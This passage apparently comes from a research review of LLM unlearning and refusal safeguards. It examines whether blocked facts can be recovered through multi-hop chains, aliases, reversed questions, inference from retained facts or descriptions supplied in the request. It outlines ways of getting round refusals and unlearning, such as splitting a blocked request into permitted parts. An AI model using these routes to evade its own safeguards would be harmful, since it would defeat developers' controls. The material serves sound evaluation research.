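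This support is still weak, because most of the other adversarial types changed the instructions or the format around the question. The model also refused too often after training, and its score on questions about related people and things fell from 85.3 to 45.6. Part of the apparent transfer may therefore come from a general tendency to say "I do not know". The same training had almost no effect on any of the scores of Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft.

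Trained refusals can also depend on the form of a question. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested questions about 200 famous people in four formats. After refusal training on Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer fell by 58% on plain questions like those in the training set, but by only 6% to 34% on the other three formats. If the refusals had depended only on the entity, the probability would have fallen further on those three formats, because the people were the same.

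Ye and colleagues then edited one layer of the model to redirect its internal representation of Stephen King to that of another person, such as Donald Trump. The probability of the correct answer to questions about King fell by 71% on plain questions and by 25% to 60% on the other formats, with a loss of at most 8% on questions about other people. The edit therefore carried over to other formats better than a trained refusal did, as one would expect on the entity view. But the researchers located the representation by averaging the model's activity at the last fragment of King's name in five sentences. They tested different question formats but not different ways of referring to King, so it is unclear whether a description would trigger the redirection.

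## The view that a blocked target can be rebuilt from what remains

A safeguard could recognise every reference to a target and still fail to prevent users from learning the blocked fact. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. The model can still state that he was born in Maine's largest city, and that Maine's largest city is Portland. A user who gets both answers can work out King's birthplace.

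In the Portland case, the fact may be absent from the model, and someone works it out again from other facts. This differs from the Jack Torrance question, where the model still holds the supposedly forgotten fact and the question retrieves it indirectly.

The argument is strong because the facts that reveal a blocked target are also needed for unrelated questions. The name of Maine's largest city, for example, has nothing to do with King, and the model needs it to answer questions about geography. If a developer removes only the target, people can still infer it, but blocking every inference would damage knowledge the model should keep. Recognizing King more reliably does not help, because some of the questions that lead to the answer are not about him. Refusals and content filters have the same weakness if someone can split a blocked request into permitted parts, which matters most for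 weapons.

A person can infer a blocked fact from a model's answers, or the model can infer it itself, either during training or while replying. Most of the evidence that blocked facts can be recovered concerns inference by a person.

### Deep unlearning

Under the standard known as deep unlearning, a model has forgotten a fact only if the fact does not follow from those it retains. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The model has deeply unlearned the target if

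target ∉ closure(K − U, R)

The closure contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. A small invented family shows what this requires:

1. Anna's child is Clara (the target).
2. Anna's husband is Ben.
3. Ben's child is Clara.
4. Clara's mother is Anna.
5. Clara's father is Ben.

The target, fact 1, can still be deduced after it is removed, although an ordinary test would count the removal as a success. Fact 4 states the same relationship in reverse, and facts 2 and 3 imply fact 1 under the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's. Removing fact 3 does not prevent this second deduction, because fact 5 implies fact 3. The developer has to remove either facts 1, 2 and 4 or facts 1, 3, 4 and 5. Both sets are minimal, so putting back any one fact would make the target deducible again.

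The researchers who proposed the standard define recall as the share of a minimal set that a method removes, using whichever set it comes closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model still gets right. A method that removed facts 1, 3 and 4 would have a recall of 75%, yet the target would still follow from facts 2 and 5, so high recall doesn't guarantee that the target can't be deduced.

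To measure this they built Eval-DU, a dataset of invented people with family relationships, birth years, birthplaces and jobs. In an early version, called EDU-RELAT, they trained four models on the dataset and then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. They compared four methods:

- gradient ascent, or training in reverse;
- preference optimisation, which makes the target less probable but limits how far the model drifts from the original;
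- task vectors, which train a copy of the model heavily on the target and then subtract the resulting change in weights;
- an adaptation of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which uses a similar overtrained copy to adjust the model's predictions.

The table gives the average accuracy that remained once recall had reached at least 80%.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Preference optimisation | Task vectors | Adapted from Eldan and Russinovich |
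|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

No method reached 80% on both measures, and even 80% accuracy would be a large loss for forgetting one fact. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy. Deep removal reduced accuracy more because one target could require removing more than ten facts. The damage was also mainly to facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 80% for biographies but dropped to about 60% for family relationships.

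The researchers also used MQuAKE, an existing collection of real-world facts that includes one-step deductions. They report that on both datasets, the methods either left the target deducible or removed too many unrelated facts.

These scores describe which facts remain in the model. The researchers' program applies the rules outside the model, so a target counts as recoverable even if the model would never combine the remaining facts. The family rules are also unusually clear-cut, because outside a dataset of this kind, one fact more often makes another likely than certain.

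### Inferences that are only probable

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) study these looser connections in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. In one of their examples, unlearning has removed the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but the model retains the facts that Fuji has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. These remaining facts make it likely, but not certain, that Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites also leave craters.

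They selected 200 facts that Llama 3 8B already knew, and another 200 for Qwen2.5 7B, from a database built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts, following links up to three steps from the target's subject. The model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept a related fact if the model chose "Yes" and its answer had an entropy of at most 1, where entropy measures uncertainty:

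H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the probabilities of the three answers. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it splits it evenly between "Yes" and "No", so the cutoff admits some fairly weak beliefs.

Wei and colleagues then gave the surviving facts to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and told it to use nothing else. The model rated how well the facts supported the target, from 0 (no support) to 5 (near certainty). The researchers calculated unlearning effectiveness the same way as forget quality, but with these ratings in place of accuracy, and averaged it over all targets.

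For comparison, the same score was calculated using only the target fact and the model's confidence in it, which is close to an ordinary unlearning test. Including the related facts lowered measured effectiveness by at least 20% in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, and by more than 30% in over half.

Those percentages make the effect look larger than it was, because many of the methods had barely worked to begin with. In 23 of the 40 combinations, effectiveness was below 0.2 even on the direct test. One method fell from 0.027 to 0.007 on Llama, a 74% reduction. Related facts did undermine unlearning that had otherwise worked, but usually by a modest amount. In the 12 combinations that scored at least 0.5 on the direct test, effectiveness fell by 2% to 31%, with a median of about 15%.

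The results also bear on the claim that blocking inferences must damage harmless knowledge, because the trade-off evidently varies by method. In general, when the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same, most of the facts supporting the target survived too. One version of preference optimisation on Llama was an exception. It left 94% of the neighbouring answers unchanged while only 6% of the supporting facts survived, and its effectiveness was still 0.585 with related facts included.

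Some of the inferences look more like good guesses. One target was the claim that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this claim, but it still assigned high confidence to the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judging model inferred the target from these two claims. But an architecture firm associated with a property company may not have designed a given building the company owns, so the same reasoning could support a false claim about another building.

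In a check on 50 facts, the judging model's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. This suggests that people find the same inferences plausible, but it does not show how often such inferences are right. The judge was also given the target, which a curious user might not have, and only had to rate the support for it. Someone who did not know the architect would have to find the useful questions and then pick B+H from everything the answers suggested. Wei and colleagues therefore measured what a capable outsider could confirm from a model's remaining beliefs, which is probably easier than discovering a fact.

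### Knowledge that comes back in the request

Users can also restore a removed concept by describing it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that understands a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

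In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and X̂ is the removed knowledge:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Given the right context, the unlearned model produces about the same outputs as the original. Retraining from scratch without any mention of tigers would not prevent this, because a model never trained on the word could still use the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need content filters even if unlearning is perfect. They expect filters to have limits too, partly because the meaning of a request depends on its context.

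Bogen, Cooper and colleagues also argue, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), that a model might still produce something resembling Spiderman even if a developer deleted every copyrighted picture of him from the training data. This is because models generalise beyond their examples. They argue that removing data therefore does not guarantee that the model's outputs will be suppressed. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) also concludes that unlearning cannot be a complete solution for knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

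How much this matters depends on the target. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to things a developer does not want a model to do, and exclude privacy. This limit is important because a model can assemble the concept of a tiger from more general concepts, but not a fact such as King's birthplace. A user who included the birthplace in the request would already know it and would learn nothing from the model repeating it.

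*UnUnlearning* has no experiments, but later work tested part of its claim. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) treat it as desirable for a model to use information that the user supplies, even after the model has unlearned it. For example, a company may have to remove someone's records from a model while that person still wants help with a document that contains them. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned about the invented authors in TOFU, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the request.

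Many of the models could not use the information in the request. On Gemma 2B, a small Google model, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. In one example, the request explained how an invented author wrote about Kuwait, and a model responded by repeating one syllable. The tiger argument implies that these models should succeed, so their failures are evidence against it as a description of existing methods.

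These failures offer little reassurance about safeguards, though, because they seem to have come from damage that unlearning did to the models. Peng and colleagues largely repaired it by adding a training term that keeps the unlearned model's answers close to the original's when the request contains the relevant facts. Averaged over three methods, scores on questions with the answer supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3 8B, out of a maximum of 1. When the request did not supply the answer, a judging model's scores changed by only two or three percentage points on average. A model can therefore forget a fact and still use it when someone provides it. However, the test covers only the simplest form of the argument, because copying an answer from the request is much easier than identifying a tiger from its features.

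Another negative result is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B forget a set of material, then showed it five examples from that set before each question. The forgotten knowledge did not return, with accuracy at 0.01%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning. But Peng and colleagues found that gradient ascent left Gemma almost unable to use information in a request, and it may have damaged Yi-6B in a similar way.

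A successful recovery can also mislead, because some tests put substantial new information into the model, as Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. A correct answer may then come from the test itself rather than from a fact that survived unlearning. This problem affects any study that uses recovery as evidence of incomplete removal, but it hardly affects Shumailov and colleagues' concern, which is what a model can do once it has the information.

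### Facts left out of the training data

Developers can also try to keep a fact out of a model by deleting it from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could infer such a fact from hints scattered across many documents.

In one experiment, researchers gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. No example named the hidden city, and every reference city was at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model could not just pick a near neighbour. Several distances together identify the city, though each one alone fits a whole circle of possible locations.

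The models correctly named the city that the code stood for 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They had no examples to consult and did not write out their reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was instead given up to 200 of the examples in the request, again without written reasoning. This suggests that the models had worked out the city during training.

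The only missing fact was the link between a code and Paris. The models already knew where Paris was and what people eat there. If a developer had removed that knowledge as well, the models could not have inferred the food from distances alone. The experiment lends some support to the entity view too, because the models identified a familiar place from indirect evidence that did not name it.

Combining several inferred facts was harder. In another task, the models learned simple arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could often state the rule, such as "add 14". When they had to apply one inferred function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though their training included examples of combining other functions.

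Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant settings, where the evidence would be more complex and mixed with irrelevant text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tested both on. Both models are now old, so the 2024 figures probably understate what current models can infer, though they don't show by how much.

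Other studies give mixed evidence. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) concludes that models have a limited ability to combine facts from training into new knowledge. The researchers tried to make the task easier by placing related facts next to each other in the training text and by training on examples of the reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is more positive, reporting that models use facts stated in earlier training to interpret later examples. It also cites experiments in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples.

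### From deducible to deduced

None of these experiments shows a model rebuilding a fact that unlearning had removed from it. Eval-DU uses fixed rules to make the deduction, and Wei and colleagues use another model. Peng and colleagues supplied the answer, and the models in *Connecting the Dots* had not undergone unlearning.

To show that a model can rebuild a removed fact, researchers would have to remove one, confirm that the model can no longer state it but can still state the facts that imply it, and then test whether the model can deduce it. They would also need a comparison model that had learned the supporting facts but never the target. If only the unlearned model succeeded, it would probably be using a trace of the original fact, but if both succeeded equally often, it would probably be deducing the fact. Most tests of unlearning with chained questions don't test this, because the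 forgotten fact is usually a link in the chain rather than the conclusion.

A model that reasons in writing is likely to miss fewer of the conclusions it could deduce, since it can set out the facts about Anna, Ben and Clara and work through them step by step. The model's missed deductions matter least when a person does the reasoning, because someone who asks who Anna's husband is, and then who his children are, can draw the conclusion themselves.

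## Does forgetting a name also block indirect questions?

Researchers have measured transfer more thoroughly for unlearning than for refusals, because they can compare a model's accuracy before and after unlearning. Most of their results suggest that unlearning transfers only partly to indirect questions. In a comparison of twelve unlearning methods, forget quality averaged about 80% on one-hop questions about a target, 72% on two-hop questions and 60% on three-hop questions. Other studies disagree about whether unlearning extends to aliases. Models can also answer some of the indirect questions correctly without the forgotten fact.

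### From edited facts to forgotten ones

The research grew out of work on editing, in which a developer replaces one fact in a model with another. If the developer changes the model's answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer to "Who is the prime minister married to?" should change too.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MQuAKE* with chains of two to four facts from the database Wikidata. They kept the chains in which the open model GPT-J knew every fact, then edited one or more facts in each. After edits with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in a single layer of the model, GPT-J gave the new fact 88.3% of the time when asked directly. But it gave the right new answer to only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions, which require combining the facts in a chain. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5% of these questions correctly.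 Letting the edited model write out its reasoning raised its multi-hop score to 19.9%.

A wrong answer in this test did not have to be the old answer, so the result shows that edits did not carry over to chains but not that the old facts survived, which is what matters for unlearning. The problem also persists in editing. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still tests ROME on MQuAKE, and scores chains separately depending on whether the edited fact comes first or second.

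In 2024, Choi and colleagues used only the original facts in MQuAKE to test unlearning. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 523 single facts, then asked multi-hop questions that depended on them. An answer counted as known if it ranked first among the model's predictions. One method combined negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the correct answers less probable, with extra training on facts the model should keep. It reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 66.8% on the single facts and from 98.1% to 90.0% on the multi-hop questions. Forget quality, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 33% on direct questions and 8% on multi-hop ones.

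The unlearning carried over only weakly to multi-hop questions, but it was weak to begin with. Accuracy also fell from 98.3% to 95.4% on multi-hop questions unrelated to the forgotten facts, so general damage to the model probably caused about a third of the small drop on the related ones. On a smaller model, Phi-3.5 Mini, forget quality was 59% on the single facts, while accuracy on the related multi-hop questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. The extra training probably explains the rise, because accuracy on the unrelated multi-hop questions rose by about as much.

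Without the extra training, gradient ascent left Llama unable to answer most questions, including those it should still have answered. Accuracy was 12.1% on the single facts, 10.3% on the multi-hop questions, and only 12% to 13% on the questions it should still have answered. Transfer looked almost perfect only because the model had stopped working. Choi and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they enlarged the forget set, which further lowered accuracy on the multi-hop questions but also lowered it on unrelated ones.

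A different problem is that accuracy on multi-hop questions tends to overstate how much of a forgotten fact is left, because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong link. In one example, the researchers asked on which continent the country of origin of a French rugby team lies. The original model named the United Kingdom instead of France, which the researchers expected, but still correctly answered Europe. A model can also do this after unlearning has removed the right link.

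### Questions drawn from the model's own knowledge

Shah and colleagues get their test questions from the model itself. Before the unlearning, they ask it about a target such as Stephen King and have a language model break the replies into triples. They then ask about each new item in the triples, and about the items those replies bring up, to build a graph of linked facts. The model also rates each fact's relevance to King so they can drop general items such as "books", and they merge aliases.

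To stop the graph from growing out of control, they shrink each level by a fixed factor α. If the first level has b items, three levels have

b × (1 + α + α²)

For the famous people in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the first level had 57.6 items on average. With α = 0.8, three levels give 57.6 × 2.44, or about 140.5 items, which matches the average Shah and colleagues report. Building each person's graph took 228 to 1,942 calls to the model.

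A path through the graph then becomes a question, such as the two-hop question about Jack Torrance. The graph can contain the model's mistakes as well as true facts, but this matters little here because the test is whether the model still gives the answers it gave before.

The twelve methods come from six basic ones:

- Gradient ascent is training in reverse.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.
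- NPO trains the model away from the correct answer without offering a replacement.
- Task vectors subtract the weight changes of a copy trained heavily on the target.
- Unlearning via logit difference (ULD) trains an assistant model on the target and subtracts its predictions from the main model's.
- In-context unlearning works by instruction alone.

Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO each appear in three versions, one plain and two with different kinds of training to protect other knowledge.

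NPO's advantage over gradient ascent is that it eases off as an answer becomes less probable. Let r be the answer's probability in the model under training divided by its probability in the original. The loss that NPO minimises is

L = −(2 ÷ β) × log σ(−β log r)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the method eases off. Differentiating L shows that NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent multiplied by

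2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

This is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and approaches 0 as r does. With β = 0.1, the setting Shah and colleagues used, the push on an answer that has become a thousand times less probable is still about two thirds of its original strength. Because the push weakens so slowly, NPO can still damage a model, as it did when Choi and colleagues left out the extra training.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on famous people, averaged over the twelve methods.

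| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy after unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Forget quality | 80% | 72% | 60% |

Forget quality fell with each added hop for all twelve methods. ULD scored highest (89%, 81% and 67%) and task vectors scored lowest (71%, 54% and 36%). The averages were similar for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B (80%, 72% and 59%) and for the invented authors in TOFU (78%, 69% and 57%), and somewhat lower for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (75%, 67% and 52%).

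The consistency is impressive, but the figures do not isolate the effect of leaving out a name. The one-hop question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" already omits King's name, as does the question about Torrance, so the drop from 80% to 72% comes mainly from the extra link. The three-hop questions also differ in kind. One asks who is married to the author of the book about Torrance, so the answer is Tabitha King, and Stephen King is only an intermediate step.

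The forget quality of 60% at three hops is also less certain than it looks. Shah and colleagues say they used only questions the model could answer before unlearning, which would make its earlier accuracy 100%, but they report 84.1%. If it was actually 100%, forget quality at three hops was 66%, and it fell less as the number of hops increased than the reported figures suggest.

Average accuracy on facts the model should have kept also fell, from 98.7% to 68.7%, so some of the forgetting at every distance was not specific to the target. The sample was small too. Each run made the model forget two of the benchmark's 200 people, and the researchers averaged three runs.

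### Aliases along the chain

Shah and colleagues also replaced intermediate entities in the two-hop questions with aliases. Average accuracy after unlearning rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, which lowers forget quality from 72% to 70%. The increase was small but appeared for every method, ranging from 1.2 to 5.2 points. Because the aliases replaced other items in the chain, not the target, the test does not show what would happen if a user referred to King as Richard Bachman.

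Prompting the model to solve the two-hop questions step by step barely changed its accuracy, which came to 26.9%. This is evidence against the idea that models fail to forget because long questions confuse them. Shah and colleagues suggest instead that models resolve the final link of a two-hop question in later layers, which unlearning leaves mostly intact, but they base this on a single example.

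Their own comparison with Jin and colleagues' benchmark does not support their further claim that older benchmarks make unlearning look more successful than it is. On that benchmark, the twelve methods cut the model's score by about half on average, from 77.3 to about 38. On the graph questions, accuracy averaged over the three distances fell by 71%, from 93.3% to 27.0%. The two scores measure different things, but the older test, which includes adversarial questions, evidently detected more surviving knowledge. The two tests also rank the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.87.

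Shah and colleagues have stronger evidence from the Harry Potter books. Gradient ascent reduced Llama's score to zero on an older test of facts from the books, but the model still answered 9% of the team's one-hop questions, 21% of the two-hop questions and 26% of the three-hop questions. Even here, the older test had already shown a problem, because the model also scored zero on knowledge it was supposed to keep.

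### Reversed questions

Dahal and colleagues also tested their unlearned models on reversed questions, which leave out the target's name without being long chains. These questions give the old answer and ask for the subject. They report how little a reply overlaps with the correct answer. The percentages below are their NPO scores converted to forget quality.

| Type of question | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
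|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60.6 | 98.9 |
| Paraphrased | 54.7 | 99.3 |
| Multi-hop | 33.1 | 99.5 |
| Reversed | 12.5 | 57.5 |

In both Llama and Mistral, the unlearning carried over least to reversed questions. This included the researchers' own method, NEDS, which trains the model to keep its answers about neighbouring facts. NEDS completely removed the answer from Llama's replies to direct and multi-hop questions, but forget quality on reversed questions was only about 70% for Llama and about 31% for Mistral.

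The pattern gives some support to the wording view. Many of the multi-hop chains start from the same subject as the direct question, for example going from a film to its director and then to the director's country, so the question can still name the subject, whereas a reversed question can't because the subject is the answer. But the reversal curse could also explain the pattern, because training a model to forget a fact in one direction may leave the other direction intact, whatever names appear in the question.

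In Mistral, forgetting transferred almost perfectly to multi-hop questions, and this is harder to explain as damage to the model than the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw. Mistral's score on facts it should have kept rose from 0.653 to 0.717, so it had not stopped answering. However, those facts were tested only with one-hop questions. Mistral may have lost some of its already modest ability to combine facts, and the test would have counted that loss as successful forgetting.

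### Six types of reasoning

Chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Qian and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark uses six types of question, each based on a form of logical inference. The alias example in the table is invented, and the others follow examples from the benchmark.

| Type | Inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A leads to B and B leads to C, so A leads to C | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? |
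| Alias | x is y, so what is true of x is true of y | Where was Richard Bachman born? |
| Rule | If A then B; A; so B | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? |
| Contrapositive | If A then B; not B; so not A | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X does not. What follows? |
| Elimination | A or B; not A; so B | The minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and is not Scrimgeour. Who is it? |
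| Overlap | x has property A and y has property A, so they share A | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? |

Some of these questions hardly test memory. Anyone who hasn't read the books can still answer the example about Dumbledore's students from the information in the question. This may be why forget quality on contrapositive questions was sometimes very low, and even negative for two methods. A model that has forgotten a fact can still answer such a question by reasoning, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model remembers the fact.

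Qian and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and three other methods. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's hidden states for text about the target towards a fixed, unrelated direction and keeps its hidden states for other text close to the original. Prefix-aware localised unlearning (PALU) makes the model's most likely choices about equally likely at the first few words of a sensitive answer. Attention shifting reduces the weight the model gives to important words in the text it should forget.

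The next table compares forget quality on direct questions, given first, with forget quality on alias questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 → 69.1 | 29.3 → 25.5 | 17.6 → 18.0 |
| NPO | 71.9 → 59.9 | 28.4 → 24.1 | 58.9 → 50.0 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 → 39.8 | 60.9 → 39.4 | 69.0 → 57.7 |
| RMU | 22.0 → 81.6 | 17.7 → 19.0 | 50.7 → 41.8 |
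| PALU | 21.0 → 76.0 | 80.4 → 82.3 | 61.9 → 40.5 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 → 61.5 | 56.5 → 36.7 | 16.1 → 29.1 |

NPO and task vectors worked less well on aliases than on usual names in all three models. On Llama, for example, NPO's score fell from 71.9% to 59.9%. But RMU's score on Llama rose from 22.0% to 81.6%, which would mean that it removed little of what the model could say about a target under its usual name but most of what it could say under an alias.

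RMU's design does not seem to explain its better results on aliases. A method that works on hidden states might reach a target under any name, as the entity view would suggest. But then RMU should also do better on aliases in the two Qwen models, and it gained 1.3 points in one and lost 8.9 in the other. It also did much worse on the usual name, which should not happen if the design were the reason.

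General damage is a more plausible explanation, though not a complete one. With Llama, the methods RMU, PALU and attention shifting all scored between 61% and 88% on alias, elimination and overlap questions, and no higher than 33% on direct questions and the other three types. The three methods work in different ways, so the shared pattern may come from how Llama handled those questions after any disturbance rather than from what it had forgotten. PALU also cut Llama's score on a separate reasoning test to about half the original. But RMU left that score almost unchanged, at 99.2%, so a broad loss of reasoning cannot explain its result. The benchmark's scores by question type cover only facts the model should forget. Alias questions about other facts would have shown whether the model could still answer that kind of question.

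Averaged over all 18 combinations of method and model, forget quality was 44% on direct questions and 47% on alias questions. Without the three odd results for Llama, the averages are 50% and 42%. Whether aliases weaken unlearning in this benchmark depends on those three results, which nobody has explained. The PALU figures need particular caution because Qian and colleagues also report an overall forget quality of 93.0% for PALU on Llama, higher than any of its scores by question type.

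The benchmark's results on chains are also less consistent than those of Shah and colleagues. Forget quality averaged 43% on chains, almost the same as on direct questions. Task vectors lost the most with distance in Shah and colleagues' test, but on the benchmark they did better on chains than on direct questions in all three models. One possible reason is that Shah and colleagues make a model forget a person, who is then usually the answer. In a chain from MQuAKE, the forgotten fact is one link, and the chain's answer differs from the direct question's.

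Qian and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model, because a setting that worked on one model could ruin another. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a method's score then depends partly on how well it was tuned. They also report that several known techniques can recover some of the removed knowledge, often more through multi-hop questions than through direct ones.

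### When the name stays in the question

Some unlearning fails on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts, even when the question names the target. In *FAITHUN*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made models forget single facts about 200 famous people, such as Tom Cruise's country of citizenship. They then asked multi-hop questions, such as which continent Tom Cruise's country of citizenship is in. The benchmark has 664 basic questions, 1,992 paraphrases and 1,714 multi-hop questions. Another 4,671 questions are about other people but have the same answers, to test whether a model has merely learned to avoid saying "United States".

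The researchers trained on plain questions and tested on multiple-choice questions with three options. They stopped each method once accuracy on the forgotten facts had dropped to 33%, the level of guessing. This makes the comparison fairer than those in the other studies, where some methods had already removed much more knowledge than others.

Their multi-hop score needs some unpacking, because it combines forgetting with retention. If F is accuracy on multi-hop questions that depend on forgotten facts and R is accuracy on multi-hop questions that do not, then

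score = ((100 − F) + R) ÷ 2 = 50 + (R − F) ÷ 2

A model that remembers everything scores about 50, and so does one that guesses at everything. Only selective forgetting, with F well below R, raises the score. On multi-hop questions, gradient ascent with training to protect other knowledge scored 53.2 on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so F was 6.4 points below R. On ordinary questions, the gap between paraphrases of the forgotten facts and questions about other facts was 43.6 points. With NPO, F was not below R on multi-hop questions.

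The researchers' own method, KLUE, changes only the 5% of neurons most closely tied to a fact. It widened the multi-hop gap to 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B and 21 points on the 9B version, but on Llama 3.2 3B it did no better than gradient ascent with protection. On three-hop questions, none of the methods made Gemma 2 2B forget selectively. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the questions' unnatural form.

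A missing name cannot explain these failures, because Tom Cruise's name is in both the direct and the multi-hop question. Either the extra link is responsible, or the model can get the answer without the forgotten fact. The second can happen in this benchmark, where one question asks for the citizenship of Hillary Clinton's father and offers the United States, Spain and Vatican City as answers. A model that no longer knew who her father was could still make a good guess.

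To test the effect of the missing name alone, researchers have to ask for the same fact with and without it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) comes close to this. Its direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and its indirect one is after how many seconds of flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Both have the same answer, but the second describes the target instead of naming it. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) separates the possible causes differently, with one test that replaces the subject with an alias, another that reverses the relation and a third that adds a reasoning step.

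*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* also counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the questions about it reveals the answer. This is stricter than averaging across questions and closer to what a privacy regulator might want. Suppose a model still answers 27% of two-hop questions correctly, as in Shah and colleagues' results. If someone asked three such questions about each fact, and the chances of a correct answer were independent, the model would reveal 1 − 0.73³, or 61%, of the facts. The chances are probably related, which would make the figure lower, but it would still be well above 27%.

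### The people and models in the tests

The models in these unlearning tests have 2 to 32 billion parameters, or weights, and anyone can download them. Unlearning methods that change the weights need access to them, so outside researchers cannot run the same tests on the leading commercial models. Those models are better at combining facts, which could make chains a more reliable way to reach information that unlearning failed to remove. The same ability could also help a model connect a description with a target it has learned to avoid.

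The questions are mostly in English, and language models wrote nearly all of them. Human reviewers found few errors. In Qian and colleagues' study, for instance, reviewers gave the questions an average quality score of at least 98 out of 100. But Qian and colleagues note that nobody has tested their chains in other languages, and that their results cover explicit facts, not copyrighted passages or harmful behaviour.

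Most of the real people in the tests are famous. A model knows many facts about a famous person, so many chains lead to them. It is also more likely to recognise them from a description, which, on the entity view, should help a safeguard carry over. Both effects would be weaker for a private person, and it is unclear which matters more. Shah and colleagues' method would have trouble settling this because it depends on the model giving consistent answers about the target before the unlearning. They expect the same difficulty with specialist knowledge, such as information about dangerous biological research or cyberattacks.

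## Does the model work out who or what is described before it answers?

Suppose a user asks where the writer of *The Shining* was born, and the model works out internally that this is Stephen King. A safeguard that follows the entity can then act, but one that follows the wording stays inactive because King's name is not in the request. The two kinds of safeguard therefore behave differently only when the model resolves a description, meaning that it works out which target the description fits. If the model never resolves it, neither kind has anything to react to.

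The best models now identify who or what is being described, without writing out intermediate steps, far more often than models from 2023 did. But no published study appears to have measured whether they do it early enough to trigger a refusal.

### The timing argument

A model usually can't reveal anything about a described person unless it works out who that person is. So if a safeguard responds to the person rather than the name, most leaks should happen when the model identifies the person only partly, or too late for the safeguard to work. This argument rests on how such questions work, and no experiment has confirmed it.

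A standard model runs through its layers once, in order, to produce each word fragment. If it identifies King in layer 20, layer 10 has already finished. Layer 10 can't use that identification at later words either, because the only information it gets from earlier words is what the layers below it computed. If a refusal starts in layer 10 whenever King is active there, his name might trigger it, but a description that the model resolves in layer 20 would not, even though later layers could still look up Portland. If the model writes the name down, the name enters at the first layer and could then trigger the refusal.

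The model may also only partly work out who is described. Its hidden state may point towards King without clearly identifying him, or it may represent him clearly in a form that the later layers do not use.

The argument has exceptions, because a model can sometimes answer without working out who or what is described. It can guess, as in the multiple-choice question about the citizenship of Hillary Clinton's father. It may also have learned to associate the description directly with the answer. Reviews of *The Shining* often mention both Jack Torrance and Stephen King, so a model could link the two without identifying the novel.

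### Where the book and the author appear

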